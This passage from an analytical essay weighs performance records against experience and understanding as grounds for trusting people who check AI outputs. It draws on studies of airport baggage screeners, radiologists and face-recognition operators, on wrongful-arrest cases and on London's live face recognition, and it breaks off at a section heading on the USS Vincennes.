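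These results are a strong reason not to accept length of service in place of measured performance, but they are weaker evidence about a handler like Anna, who has worked with a single system for two years. The radiologists reported only whether they had used AI tools of any kind, and had just a short introduction to the one in the study. They also saw probabilities without explanations, so the study cannot show whether understanding would have protected them. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question with a test of ten sonographers, who estimated fetal age from scans with the help of an explainable model. Their trust, reliance and performance varied from person to person, which is another reason to test operators individually.

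### What longer practice might change

Defenders of understanding or familiarity can fairly object that most of these experiments tested beginners. Used-car buyers and online volunteers used an unfamiliar system for less than an hour and never again. Some experiments use invented tasks, such as recommending food to aliens, which make it easier to control what participants already know. Lai and colleagues warn that results from such tasks may not apply to real work. The explanations may also have been poor, like the heatmaps that Rudin criticises.

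*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) examined how much chance people had to learn in the 74 papers collected by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included any groups that received such feedback. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, most participants had no opportunity to develop a reliable intuition about the system.

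Whether explanations help seems to depend heavily on feedback. Berger and colleagues compared each human–AI team with whichever partner was better alone. Teams that had explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner (g = −0.31). Teams that had both did somewhat better (g = 0.30), although the interval around that estimate (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. People may need to see when the system was right before they can learn which explanations to believe. But none of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

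Wood could use this result to support his proposal that handlers should train with a system and see its mistakes. Behzad and colleagues' participants, who did relatively well, also got feedback after every decision. But anyone who knows enough to give such feedback can also score the operator. At an airport, Ben could learn from both explanations and feedback, and his supervisor would also have his results. An analyst who predicts an enemy's intentions may get explanations for years without finding out which predictions were right. That analyst has no performance record that understanding could replace, and works under the conditions in which explanations have had the worst results.

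## What a performance record can and cannot show

Experiments give a supervisor little reason to accept an operator's understanding in place of scores, so it matters how much can be concluded from the scores. On the test of 1,000 images, Anna found 45 of the 50 threats and Ben found 40. Anna also flagged 95 of the 950 harmless images, and Ben flagged 38. Only the difference in false alarms is large enough to rely on.

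### Luck in a test of 50 threats

Anna's hit rate of 90% is an estimate of her true hit rate, the share of threats like these that she would find in a much longer test. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in that estimate as a range constructed to contain the true rate in about 95 tests out of 100. Anna's interval runs from about 79% to 96%, and Ben's from about 67% to 89%, so their true hit rates could easily be the same. Suppose an airport had 100 screeners who all had a true hit rate of 85%. On a test of 50 threats, about 22 of them would do at least as well as Anna by chance, and about 21 would do at least as badly as Ben, so these scores would give the airport no reason to promote the first group or retrain the second.

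The false-alarm rates are more precise because the test included 950 harmless images. Anna's interval is 8% to 12% and Ben's is 3% to 5%, so Ben does raise fewer false alarms.

To find out whether Anna also finds more threats, the supervisor needs a longer test. The number of threats each operator must see to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

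Here p₁ and p₂ are the true hit rates, and 7.84 reflects the 80% chance and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the hit rates are 90% and 80%, each operator needs about 200 threats. If they are 90% and 85%, each needs about 680. The supervisor can use fewer threats by giving both operators the same images and looking only at those on which they disagree. If Ben never found a threat that Anna missed, about 80 would be enough to detect the ten-point gap.

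An operator with a perfect score may still miss some threats. If an operator misses a share m of all threats, the probability of catching every threat in a test of n is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. A perfect score on 50 threats is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 threats without a miss. If threat image projection shows a screener two fictional threats per shift, that takes 150 shifts.

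With enough time, more testing can solve this problem by enlarging the small sample, which an operator's understanding of the detector cannot do.

### The detector's share of the record

Suppose the airport runs the detector alone on the same 1,000 images, and the detector flags exactly the 140 that Anna flagged. Suppose also that Ben sometimes dismisses the detector's alerts but never adds his own.

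| | Detector alone | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats flagged, out of 50 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| Harmless images flagged, out of 950 | 95 | 95 | 38 |
| Detector errors corrected, out of 100 | | 0 | 57 |
| New errors introduced | | 0 | 5 |

Anna's record is the same as the detector's, so any feel she has for the detector did not change a single decision. It made 100 errors and she corrected none of them, so by the same 3/n rule she probably corrects fewer than 3% of its errors in general. She may have studied every image and agreed with the detector each time, or accepted its output without looking.

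Ben's own record shows that he removed 57 of the 95 false alerts but also 5 of the 45 true ones, which reduced total errors from 100 to 48. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the five threats were.

But the airport could also have reduced false alerts by making the detector less sensitive, so it should check whether Ben does better than that. If the evidence is equally spread for threats and for harmless images, a detector set to Ben's 4% false-alarm rate would find about 79% of threats, almost the same as his 80%. With the unequal spread that Sterchi and colleagues estimated for screeners, it would find about 85%. Their estimate may not apply to a detector, but the airport can find out how a stricter setting performs by running the same images again. If the stricter detector does as well as Ben, his knowledge of its errors has achieved no more than adjusting the machine would.

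The test is even less informative about the errors that matter most. It gave Ben 95 opportunities to dismiss a false alert, but only five to catch a threat that the detector had missed. He caught none of the five, but with so few cases, he might still catch as many as 45% of such threats in the long run. His understanding ought to help him catch them, since he knows that the detector misses blades seen edge-on.

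Operators therefore need to be scored on cases where the machine errs. If the detector is right on 90% of images, anyone who always agrees with it will score 90%, and a supervisor can distinguish that person from a careful operator with the same score only by looking at the cases the machine got wrong. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) summarises evidence that cancer-detection software helps readers of breast X-rays when it is accurate, but that they miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when it fails. An average over all cases could hide this harm.

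An airport could collect 100 threats that its detector misses and 100 harmless images that the detector wrongly marks, and spread them over many ordinary shifts. If operators saw them all in one session, they would soon learn to distrust the detector and might catch errors they would normally accept. The supervisor would also have to report these results separately from the overall score, because the detector is wrong much less often in ordinary work.

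### When threats are rare

In Anna and Ben's test, 5% of images contained a threat. Real threats are far less common. If b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged bag contains a threat is

b × h / [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

If one bag in 10,000 contained a threat, only about one in 1,100 of Anna's alarms would be real, compared with one in 500 of Ben's. On the test, 32% of Anna's alarms and 51% of Ben's were real. The shares would fall because threats were rarer, not because either operator had become worse. Supervisors should therefore know how common threats are before they judge a screener's ability by the share of alarms that turn out to be real.

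This calculation assumes that operators find the same share of threats when threats are rare as when they are common, which is probably too optimistic. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The participants made about four times as many errors when 1% of the pictures contained a tool as when half did. When common and rare targets appeared in the same test, people missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of a rarer kind and 52% of the rarest.

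Trained people are also affected. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) gave new American screeners five sets of bags in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

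People can miss very rare items far more often than common ones. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden objects in luggage. How often an item appeared accounted for 92% of the variation in how often players found it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professionals, but a screener's overall record could also hide poor detection of rare threats if most test threats are common types such as pocket knives.

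In the most realistic study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of patients with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. Together they missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Nine months later, six of them examined all 100 cases in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

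The two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer. The radiologists knew that the later session could not affect any patient, though Evans and colleagues reasonably point out that this should have made them less careful. Sensitivity, measured by d', was also lower in the clinic (about 1.4 compared with 1.8), so something besides a greater reluctance to report cancer may have contributed.

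In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The main effect of making targets rare was that people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (g = −1.80). Their ability to tell targets from other images did not change reliably (g = 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results and that the true shift is smaller. One exception is *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, which reports no increase in missed targets when they were rare, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

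A supervisor can therefore use a test with many threats to compare how well operators tell threats from non-threats, but should expect lower hit rates in real work. If Anna's sensitivity stayed at 2.56 and she raised her criterion enough to cut her false-alarm rate from 10% to 2%, her hit rate would fall from 90% to about 69%.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that an image was harmless, which may teach people to expect harmless images. Threat image projection gives no message when a screener correctly passes a bag, so it may avoid this problem. Brief bursts of frequent targets may also help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that researchers tried. Only these bursts, combined with feedback, helped people find more of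 the rare targets, but they also caused more false alarms.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to check how well radiologists perform. This would give realistic scores, but slowly, since each radiologist in their study saw only about eight inserted cases, far too few to judge an individual. To keep threats at 1% of bags and still show every screener 200 of them, an airport would need 20,000 bags per screener. At one threat in 10,000, it would need two million. Most airports will therefore have to accept tests in which threats are more common than in real work. Knowing the work well is not a substitute for testing, because all 14 radiologists had at least five years of experience and the group still missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic.

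### Missing answers and unrepresentative tests

All these calculations depend on someone knowing the right answers. For airport screeners, planting threats is the only practical way to measure misses. If an airport instead opened bags that a screener had passed, with one threat in 10,000 bags and a hit rate of 90%, it would have to open about 90,000 of them to find each real threat the screener missed.

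Sometimes the correct answer used to score a decision is itself a matter of judgement. When a patient develops breast cancer, reviewers may go back to an earlier X-ray and decide whether a radiologist should have seen it. According to Evans and colleagues, estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, partly depending on whether the reviewers know about the later diagnosis. The same radiologist could therefore seem to miss three times as many cancers under one review procedure as under another. Hiding the later diagnosis from reviewers makes comparisons fairer, and using several independent reviewers can show how much their judgements differ.

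Better testing cannot solve this problem for forecasts of what an enemy intends. Staff can score an analyst on past campaigns or invented exercises, but the analyst may recognise the campaign, and whoever invents the exercise also decides what the enemy wants. Others therefore have to judge the analyst's reasons, which are much weaker grounds for trust than a screener's scores.

Test cases can also differ from those in real use, even when the correct answer to every test case is known. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, describe how the US Army tested the Patriot missile-defence system before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The tests included a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the invasion, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions, many with features that the tests had not included.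 Even if the simulated flights had resembled the real ones, 300 of them without an error would have been compatible with an error rate of 1%, or 100 errors in 10,000 flights.

Testers can reduce this risk by sampling cases from actual work and reporting scores separately for different conditions, but each condition then needs enough cases of its own. Showing a miss rate below 1% for each of ten types of weapon would take about 3,000 threats per operator, so any practical test will leave gaps.

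If Ben knows what the test covered, he can partly make up for those gaps by asking for a search or a second opinion when a bag is unlike any in the test. His supervisor can check that he does this by occasionally giving him unfamiliar bags and counting how often he asks for help, but a few bags chosen by testers cannot show how he will respond to every other kind of unfamiliar bag.

### People who learn the test

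Smugglers can choose how to pack a threat, so they can exploit a weakness that an average hides. Suppose the five threats that the detector missed were all blades seen edge-on, and that it caught everything else. Anna's 90% average would then combine a score of zero on edge-on blades with a perfect score on all other threats. A smuggler who discovered this, perhaps by carrying harmless objects through and watching which bags staff searched, would pack every blade edge-on. Anna would miss them all, and so would Ben if he continued only to drop alerts.

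An average score is a poor guide to performance against someone who looks for the weakest point. Airports can send testers to smuggle weapons past the screeners, reward them for inventing new methods, and judge operators by their worst category as well as their average. But testers can only include tricks they have thought of. Someone who knows why the detector misses thin objects may anticipate tricks that nobody has tried. Ben's failure to catch the five blades shows that he also has to act on what he knows.

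Operators can also learn to recognise the test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners recognise some projected threats because they look artificial. A projected gun may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 projections from their own airport and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags.

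The screeners had an hour of instruction on what to look for and could study each image, so they may notice fewer flaws on an ordinary shift. Still, a screener who learned to spot the projections could earn a high hit rate without being equally good at finding weapons. Many airports send screeners back for training if they score below the minimum, so screeners have a reason to learn whatever raises their scores.

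Better testing can remove much of this problem. The airport could project threats only into bags, replace images before screeners learn to recognise them, and compare each screener's hit rates on realistic and unrealistic images. If a screener found 98% of the artificial-looking threats and 75% of the others, the average would overstate how well they find realistic ones. The airport could also run occasional tests with real objects in real bags, which contain no projection to recognise.

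### When a record expires

Hatherley warns that updates can also make a record out of date, even when they improve the detector. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor now trusts it in the cases where it is most likely to be wrong.

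To test this, Bansal and colleagues built an online game in which people decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer. Players could accept it, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay for a guaranteed correct answer, which left them with no net gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average. Players could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. Its errors followed a simple pattern, such as occurring on blue squares.

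After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers increased Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, Marvin's errors stayed within the old pattern, for example only on small blue squares, and these players earned more than before. For others, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it had got right before the change. These players had to learn the new pattern and did worse than they would have with the less accurate version.

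The patterns were arbitrary, so players could learn them only through experience. The game is therefore a good model of familiarity but a poor one of explanatory understanding. Players also got feedback after every round, which let them recover. Anna gets much less feedback at an airport and could keep trusting an old feeling for months.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

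compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Researchers trained models on 200 examples, then replaced them with models trained on 5,000. In a task that predicted deaths in hospital, the new version of one simple model was clearly better overall, but its compatibility score was 40%, meaning it made errors on 60% of the cases the old version had got right.

An update can introduce many new errors even when its compatibility score is high. Suppose the airport installs a detector that judges 920 of the 1,000 test images correctly, up from 900 with the old detector. If it gets 850 of those 900 right again, its compatibility score is 94%. But 50 of its 80 errors are on images that the old detector judged correctly, so most of its mistakes would be new to Ben.

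Developers can reduce this disruption. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty during training for each case that the old version had judged correctly and the new one got wrong. A moderate penalty often made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one reduced accuracy more. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adjusted the training to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. But if every screener had a personal version of the detector, the airport could no longer pool their results or assume that what one screener had learned would help another.

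A performance record stops being good evidence when something that affected the scores changes, such as the detector, the mix of bags, the operator's habits or the threats, rather than after a fixed time. Razin and Alexander argue that testers should keep reassessing AI systems after people start using them, and should include the operators in the tests. When the detector is updated, a sensible first step is to run the old and new versions on the stored images, so that operators can practise on the cases where the results differ.

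The update affects Anna's and Ben's records differently. If Anna keeps accepting every output, the airport can predict her new score by testing the detector alone. Ben's record reflects his own choices about which alerts to drop, so he has to take a new test. His list of the detector's errors may also be out of date, although some of the reasons behind it may still hold. For example, a blade seen edge-on will still appear as a thin line in the X-ray, whatever the software does with it. Familiarity is the hardest to update, because Anna cannot inspect a feeling to find out which parts of it still apply.

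Retesting also takes time. If a screener sees two projected threats per shift, collecting 200 results takes 100 shifts, or about five months. A manufacturer that issues updates every three months will change the detector before the airport has a precise hit rate for any one screener. The airport can get a faster answer by combining results from fifty screeners, who would see 200 projected threats in two days. That is enough to detect a serious fall in their average hit rate, but not to identify which screeners have adapted well. Until the airport knows that, it can have a second screener check their decisions on the kinds of bag where the old and new versions of the detector disagree.

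## Surveillance: people who check face-recognition matches

Face matching allows a more direct comparison of the three grounds for trust than baggage screening does. Researchers can use photographs of people they have already identified to test operators, and employers record each operator's length of service and training. Some of the best operators follow a method they can explain, while others rely on natural ability.

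Face-recognition software compares one face with many stored ones and scores how similar they are. An investigator with a picture from a security camera gets a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces in a database. Police scanning a crowd get a live alert when a passer-by resembles someone on a watchlist. In both cases someone has to decide whether the match is right, and the person they are looking for may not be in the database or the crowd.

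### Passport staff and their software

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested Australian passport staff on lists like those they check at work. Each participant saw a passport photograph above eight faces that the software had picked from a database of more than a million. They had 18 seconds to find the same person or say that the person was absent. Half the lists included the right person, in a photograph from an earlier passport application.

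Ordinary passport staff, who checked about 60 lists a day in their jobs, were right 48.1% of the time, and untrained people 47.6%. Always answering "not there" would have scored 50% but never caught a fraud. Seven specialist examiners, who spend much of their day comparing faces, averaged 69.1%. With so few of them, the true average for such examiners could be anywhere from about 53% to 85%, but their lead over the other groups was statistically significant. The examiners overlooked the right person about as often as everyone else but picked a wrong person less often.

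These results are strong evidence against trusting familiarity by itself. The ordinary staff had worked at the passport office for 8.2 years on average and used this software every day, so they resemble Wood's handlers more closely than the participants in most experiments do. Yet their accuracy was unrelated to their length of service, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. An earlier paper, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), reported similar results when officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs, and neither experience nor training predicted who did well.

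Wood could reply that passport staff have little chance to learn. By one estimate, only about 1 in 400 applications is fraudulent, and an officer who misses a fraud will probably never find out. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, that is a poor environment for developing intuition. These results therefore count against treating length of service as a sign of skill, but not against familiarity gained with good feedback.

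### Courses in comparing faces

Many organisations accept attendance at a training course as proof of competence. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 11 such courses and tested four. Two one-hour online courses did not make students more accurate. A half-day course did not help 204 Australian government staff, who had compared faces at work for an average of seven years. Even so, 93% of them believed they had improved, compared with 31% of a control group who took an unrelated course.

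A three-day course for British police taught the examiners' method of comparing faces feature by feature. The 32 trainees improved on a standard test with good photographs, reaching 93%. They did not improve on a test that resembled their casework, in which they compared a clear photograph with a poorer one, such as a still from a security camera. They scored 72% afterward, while students who had not taken the course scored 71%.

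A certificate from one of these courses is therefore weak evidence of skill, and so is the trainee's own sense of progress. Longer training may work, and Towler and colleagues did not test the years of mentoring and feedback that examiners also get. But only two of the 11 courses mentioned error rates, so trainees could finish most of them more confident without learning how hard the task is.

### Examiners and super-recognisers

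Examiners work slowly and write reports that other people can question. Super-recognisers, whom researchers and some police forces find by testing, have an unusual natural ability to recognise faces. They seem to rely on quick, intuitive judgements, which are hard to give reasons for. Where they look may partly explain their ability. According to *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition*, they take in parts of the face that are more useful for telling people apart.

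*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested 57 examiners, 30 reviewers (who make faster, less rigorous comparisons), 13 super-recognisers and two control groups on difficult pairs of faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) used an international proficiency test of 20 pairs, and also tested seven super-recognisers on the passport candidate lists. For pairs, both studies measured accuracy as the chance that someone gives a higher "same person" rating to a random matching pair than to a random non-matching one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

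| | Candidate lists, share correct | Phillips and colleagues, median | Proficiency test, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 69% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Super-recognisers | 76% | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Passport staff or reviewers | 48% | 0.87 | not tested |
| Untrained people | 48% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The differences between examiners and super-recognisers were not statistically significant in any of these tests. People who can say little about how they recognise a face can therefore be about as accurate as people who can explain their method. Researchers choose super-recognisers for their high scores, but super-recognisers also kept doing well on new tests. A supervisor who relies on performance records needs past scores to predict later ones in this way. Job titles are less informative, because each specialist group in Phillips and colleagues' study included at least one person who did worse than the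 typical student.

The two groups make different mistakes, however. When super-recognisers were wrong on the proficiency test, they were often highly confident that two different people were the same person, a mistake that could help to convict someone innocent. No examiner did this, but 16 examiners judging seven non-matching pairs had only 112 chances to do so, and their true rate could still be nearly 3%. Examiners also took longer, averaging 8.7 hours compared with 1.1 for super-recognisers, and called nearly 10% of pairs inconclusive, compared with 0.3%.

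Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, also found that super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends of the scale, while examiners used the whole scale and agreed with one another more. It is less certain that super-recognisers usually lean towards "same person". Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, cite an earlier study in which super-recognisers needed more evidence than other people before calling two faces a match.

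Which group to trust depends partly on the job. Examiners did no better than students when they saw a pair of faces for two seconds, but did better when they had 30 seconds. Super-recognisers did well even in two seconds, which makes them a better choice for checking live alerts. A court has more time and needs reasons it can examine, so it has more reason to prefer an examiner.

Those reasons can still support a wrong answer. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes how American police arrested Steve Talley after a series of bank robberies in 2014. His estranged ex-wife said he was the robber in the security footage, and an FBI facial examiner agreed. Talley spent almost two months in maximum-security detention before it turned out that he was not the robber.

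Examiners' reasons are also about faces, so an examiner may be able to say why two noses differ without knowing why the software ranked one face above another. Examiners' success is therefore good evidence that a careful method helps, but only indirect evidence that understanding why the software produces its rankings does.

### Seeing the software's answer first

Phillips and colleagues also tested four algorithms built between 2015 and 2017. The oldest scored 0.68, the same as the typical student, and the newest scored 0.96. Those scores are now out of date, and the study of where super-recognisers look describes current algorithms as at least equal to the best people.

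The most useful result came from averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm. The median score was a perfect 1.0, higher than from averaging two examiners' ratings. The examiners had not seen the algorithm's ratings, so each could make up for the other's mistakes. An investigator with a candidate list lacks this independence, because the software has already selected the faces as likely matches.

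Howard and colleagues studied how seeing an answer first affects people's judgments of faces. They asked 376 volunteers to judge 12 pairs of faces. Some judged the pairs unaided, while others saw a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the "same person" or "different people". Each pair carried one label for half of the volunteers who saw labels and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels did not help them find the right answer.

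| Label | Matching pairs called "same" | Non-matching pairs called "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels changed how readily the volunteers said "same" but did not reliably change their ability to tell matching from non-matching pairs. The effect was the same size whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement.

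These were members of the public judging a few faces on paper, and they still rejected three-quarters of the false "same person" labels. Professionals might do better, but conditions at work can make the problem worse. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm's answer had more influence when faces were partly hidden. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that its influence also grew when people had to hurry. That paper describes an earlier experiment in which people followed an algorithm's labels even after researchers told them to ignore the labels.

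Every live alert is a suggested match, so any such influence pushes the officer towards accepting it. Better software reduces the number of false matches but may make the remaining ones harder to catch. White and colleagues suggest that searching a very large database produces closer lookalikes, and Howard and colleagues warn that people and algorithms may confuse the same faces.

One remedy is to have an operator judge the two images before seeing the software's score, then combine the answers. The EU rule that two people verify a biometric match would offer more protection if neither knew the other's decision. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that software can help people notice rare mismatches, so hiding its answer altogether would remove that help.

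### The arrest of Robert Dillon

In 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon for a crime he had not committed. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) describes the case using his lawsuit and an interview with his lawyer. In November 2023 a man had reportedly tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Police there sent security footage to neighbouring agencies, and the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran an image of the man through a face-recognition system, which returned Dillon as a possible match with a figure of 93%.

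The investigator therefore had a grainy image, a photograph of a man who resembled the person in it, and a high percentage score. His colleagues had given him a lead, but it is unclear whether anyone told him what the score meant. Face-recognition scores normally measure how alike two images are, not the chance that they show the same person. Dillon's lawyers also point out that the system returns a list even when the offender is not in the database, in which case every name on it is wrong.

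Suppose half of all offenders are in a database, and the software lists those offenders among its top eight candidates 90% of the time. In 55% of searches, all eight candidates would be innocent. The average candidate would have less than a 6% chance of being the offender, although those at the top of the list would have a higher chance.

The investigator also had a witness, a restaurant employee who picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup. But the software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, and the same resemblance could have misled the employee. Because the two identifications were not independent, the second added little evidence, as with the followers of Goldman's guru.

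Other evidence pointed away from Dillon. An employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. A search of licence-plate readers found no record of his car in the area. When an officer telephoned him, he denied any involvement and described a scar from his hairline to his nose. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* quotes the complaint, which alleges that the investigator treated the match as nearly certain and left important evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. If so, whoever approved the warrant trusted the investigator without the information needed to doubt him. These are claims in a lawsuit, and the sheriff's office declined to comment.

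A record of face-matching scores might have helped a little. If the investigator had done badly on the passport test, his supervisor could have asked an examiner to compare the images. But even the examiners, working from good passport photographs, were wrong about 31% of the lists. The strongest evidence in Dillon's favour was also unrelated to his face, so a face-matching test would not have shown whether the investigator could be relied on to look for it.

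Knowing that the software can return a list of innocent people would have given him a reason to look, even if he did not know how the algorithm compared the faces. But two other cases suggest that knowing a match is only a lead may not be enough.

In Kentucky, a detective in the Florence Police Department allegedly relied only on a face-recognition match to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as a suspect in a cheque fraud. According to the lawsuit, department policy at the time was to treat a match only as a lead. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to proceed, holding that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

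Two North Dakota police forces saw the same match and reached different decisions. Police in Fargo used it to obtain a warrant for Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and spent more than five months in jail. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* says that the neighbouring West Fargo force, which held the licence for the software, had a policy against relying on a match alone. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* says that, according to her lawsuit, West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. If that account is right, West Fargo police needed only to follow their policy, not to be better at recognising faces or know more about the algorithm.

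Police could test whether an investigator looks for evidence against a match. They could prepare old case files in which the software's leading candidate is innocent, include evidence such as a distant address or a missing scar, and count how often the investigator finds it. The results would be a performance record for the whole decision, not just the face comparison.

Nobody knows how often face-recognition matches lead to wrongful arrests. Attack of the Fanboy quotes Clare Garvie of the Policing Project as saying there are at least 16 known cases. An error rate can't be calculated from that count because it leaves out correct arrests and any mistakes that nobody has traced to the software. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told the same outlet that some police deliberately avoid recording their use of AI, which would also make it impossible to score their decisions.

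### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police is one of Europe's leading users of live face recognition. Its cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of about 17,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. In an operation the newspaper watched, the system alerted an officer in a control van to a match, and officers nearby stopped and questioned the person. The force plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

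The official error figures are very low. The Met told The Straits Times that it scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and had 10 false alerts, about one in 300,000 faces. In a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, it scanned 470,000 faces, made 173 arrests and recorded one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

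A low rate of false alerts per face scanned does not show that most alerts are useful. Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, reports that British Transport Police scanned more than half a million faces in a separate London trial, again with one false alert, but made no arrests. The rate of false alerts was about the same as in Croydon. A likely reason for the difference in arrests is that fewer wanted people walked past the cameras, though the watchlists may also have differed.

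These figures leave out information that would help someone decide whether to trust the officers. They do not show how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed, so they give no hit rate, and they do not separate the officers' performance from the software's. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* gives a slightly different total of eight false identifications and says police checked four of the people. Officers may have recognised the other four alerts as false or lost sight of the people. Even if they rejected all four, eight cases are too few to show how well officers catch the software's mistakes.

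The Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false live alert, but police detained Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after the system misidentified him in 2024. He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's use of the technology, and the High Court ruled against them in April 2026. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* cites research suggesting that live alerts change whom officers find suspicious, which would make officers a weaker check on the software.

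Officers who stop someone usually find out quickly whether the alert was right, so they get better feedback than passport staff. But the whole force gets about 10 false alerts a year, so most officers will rarely have one to reject, and collecting 100 such cases would take ten years.

The Met could test its officers much sooner by adding known false matches to the alerts they review and telling them the answer before anyone stops a passer-by. White and colleagues suggested something similar for candidate lists, with tests built into the software. To measure missed matches, the Met could put volunteers on the watchlist and have them walk past the cameras.

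## Defence: air defence and targeting

A police officer who stops the wrong passer-by usually finds out within minutes. Air-defence crews also tend to learn of a mistake quickly, but only after the missile has hit. Official inquiries into two such mistakes make it possible to examine what a better performance record or a better understanding of the model would have changed. People who choose ground targets may never learn whether they were right.

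### The USS Vincennes

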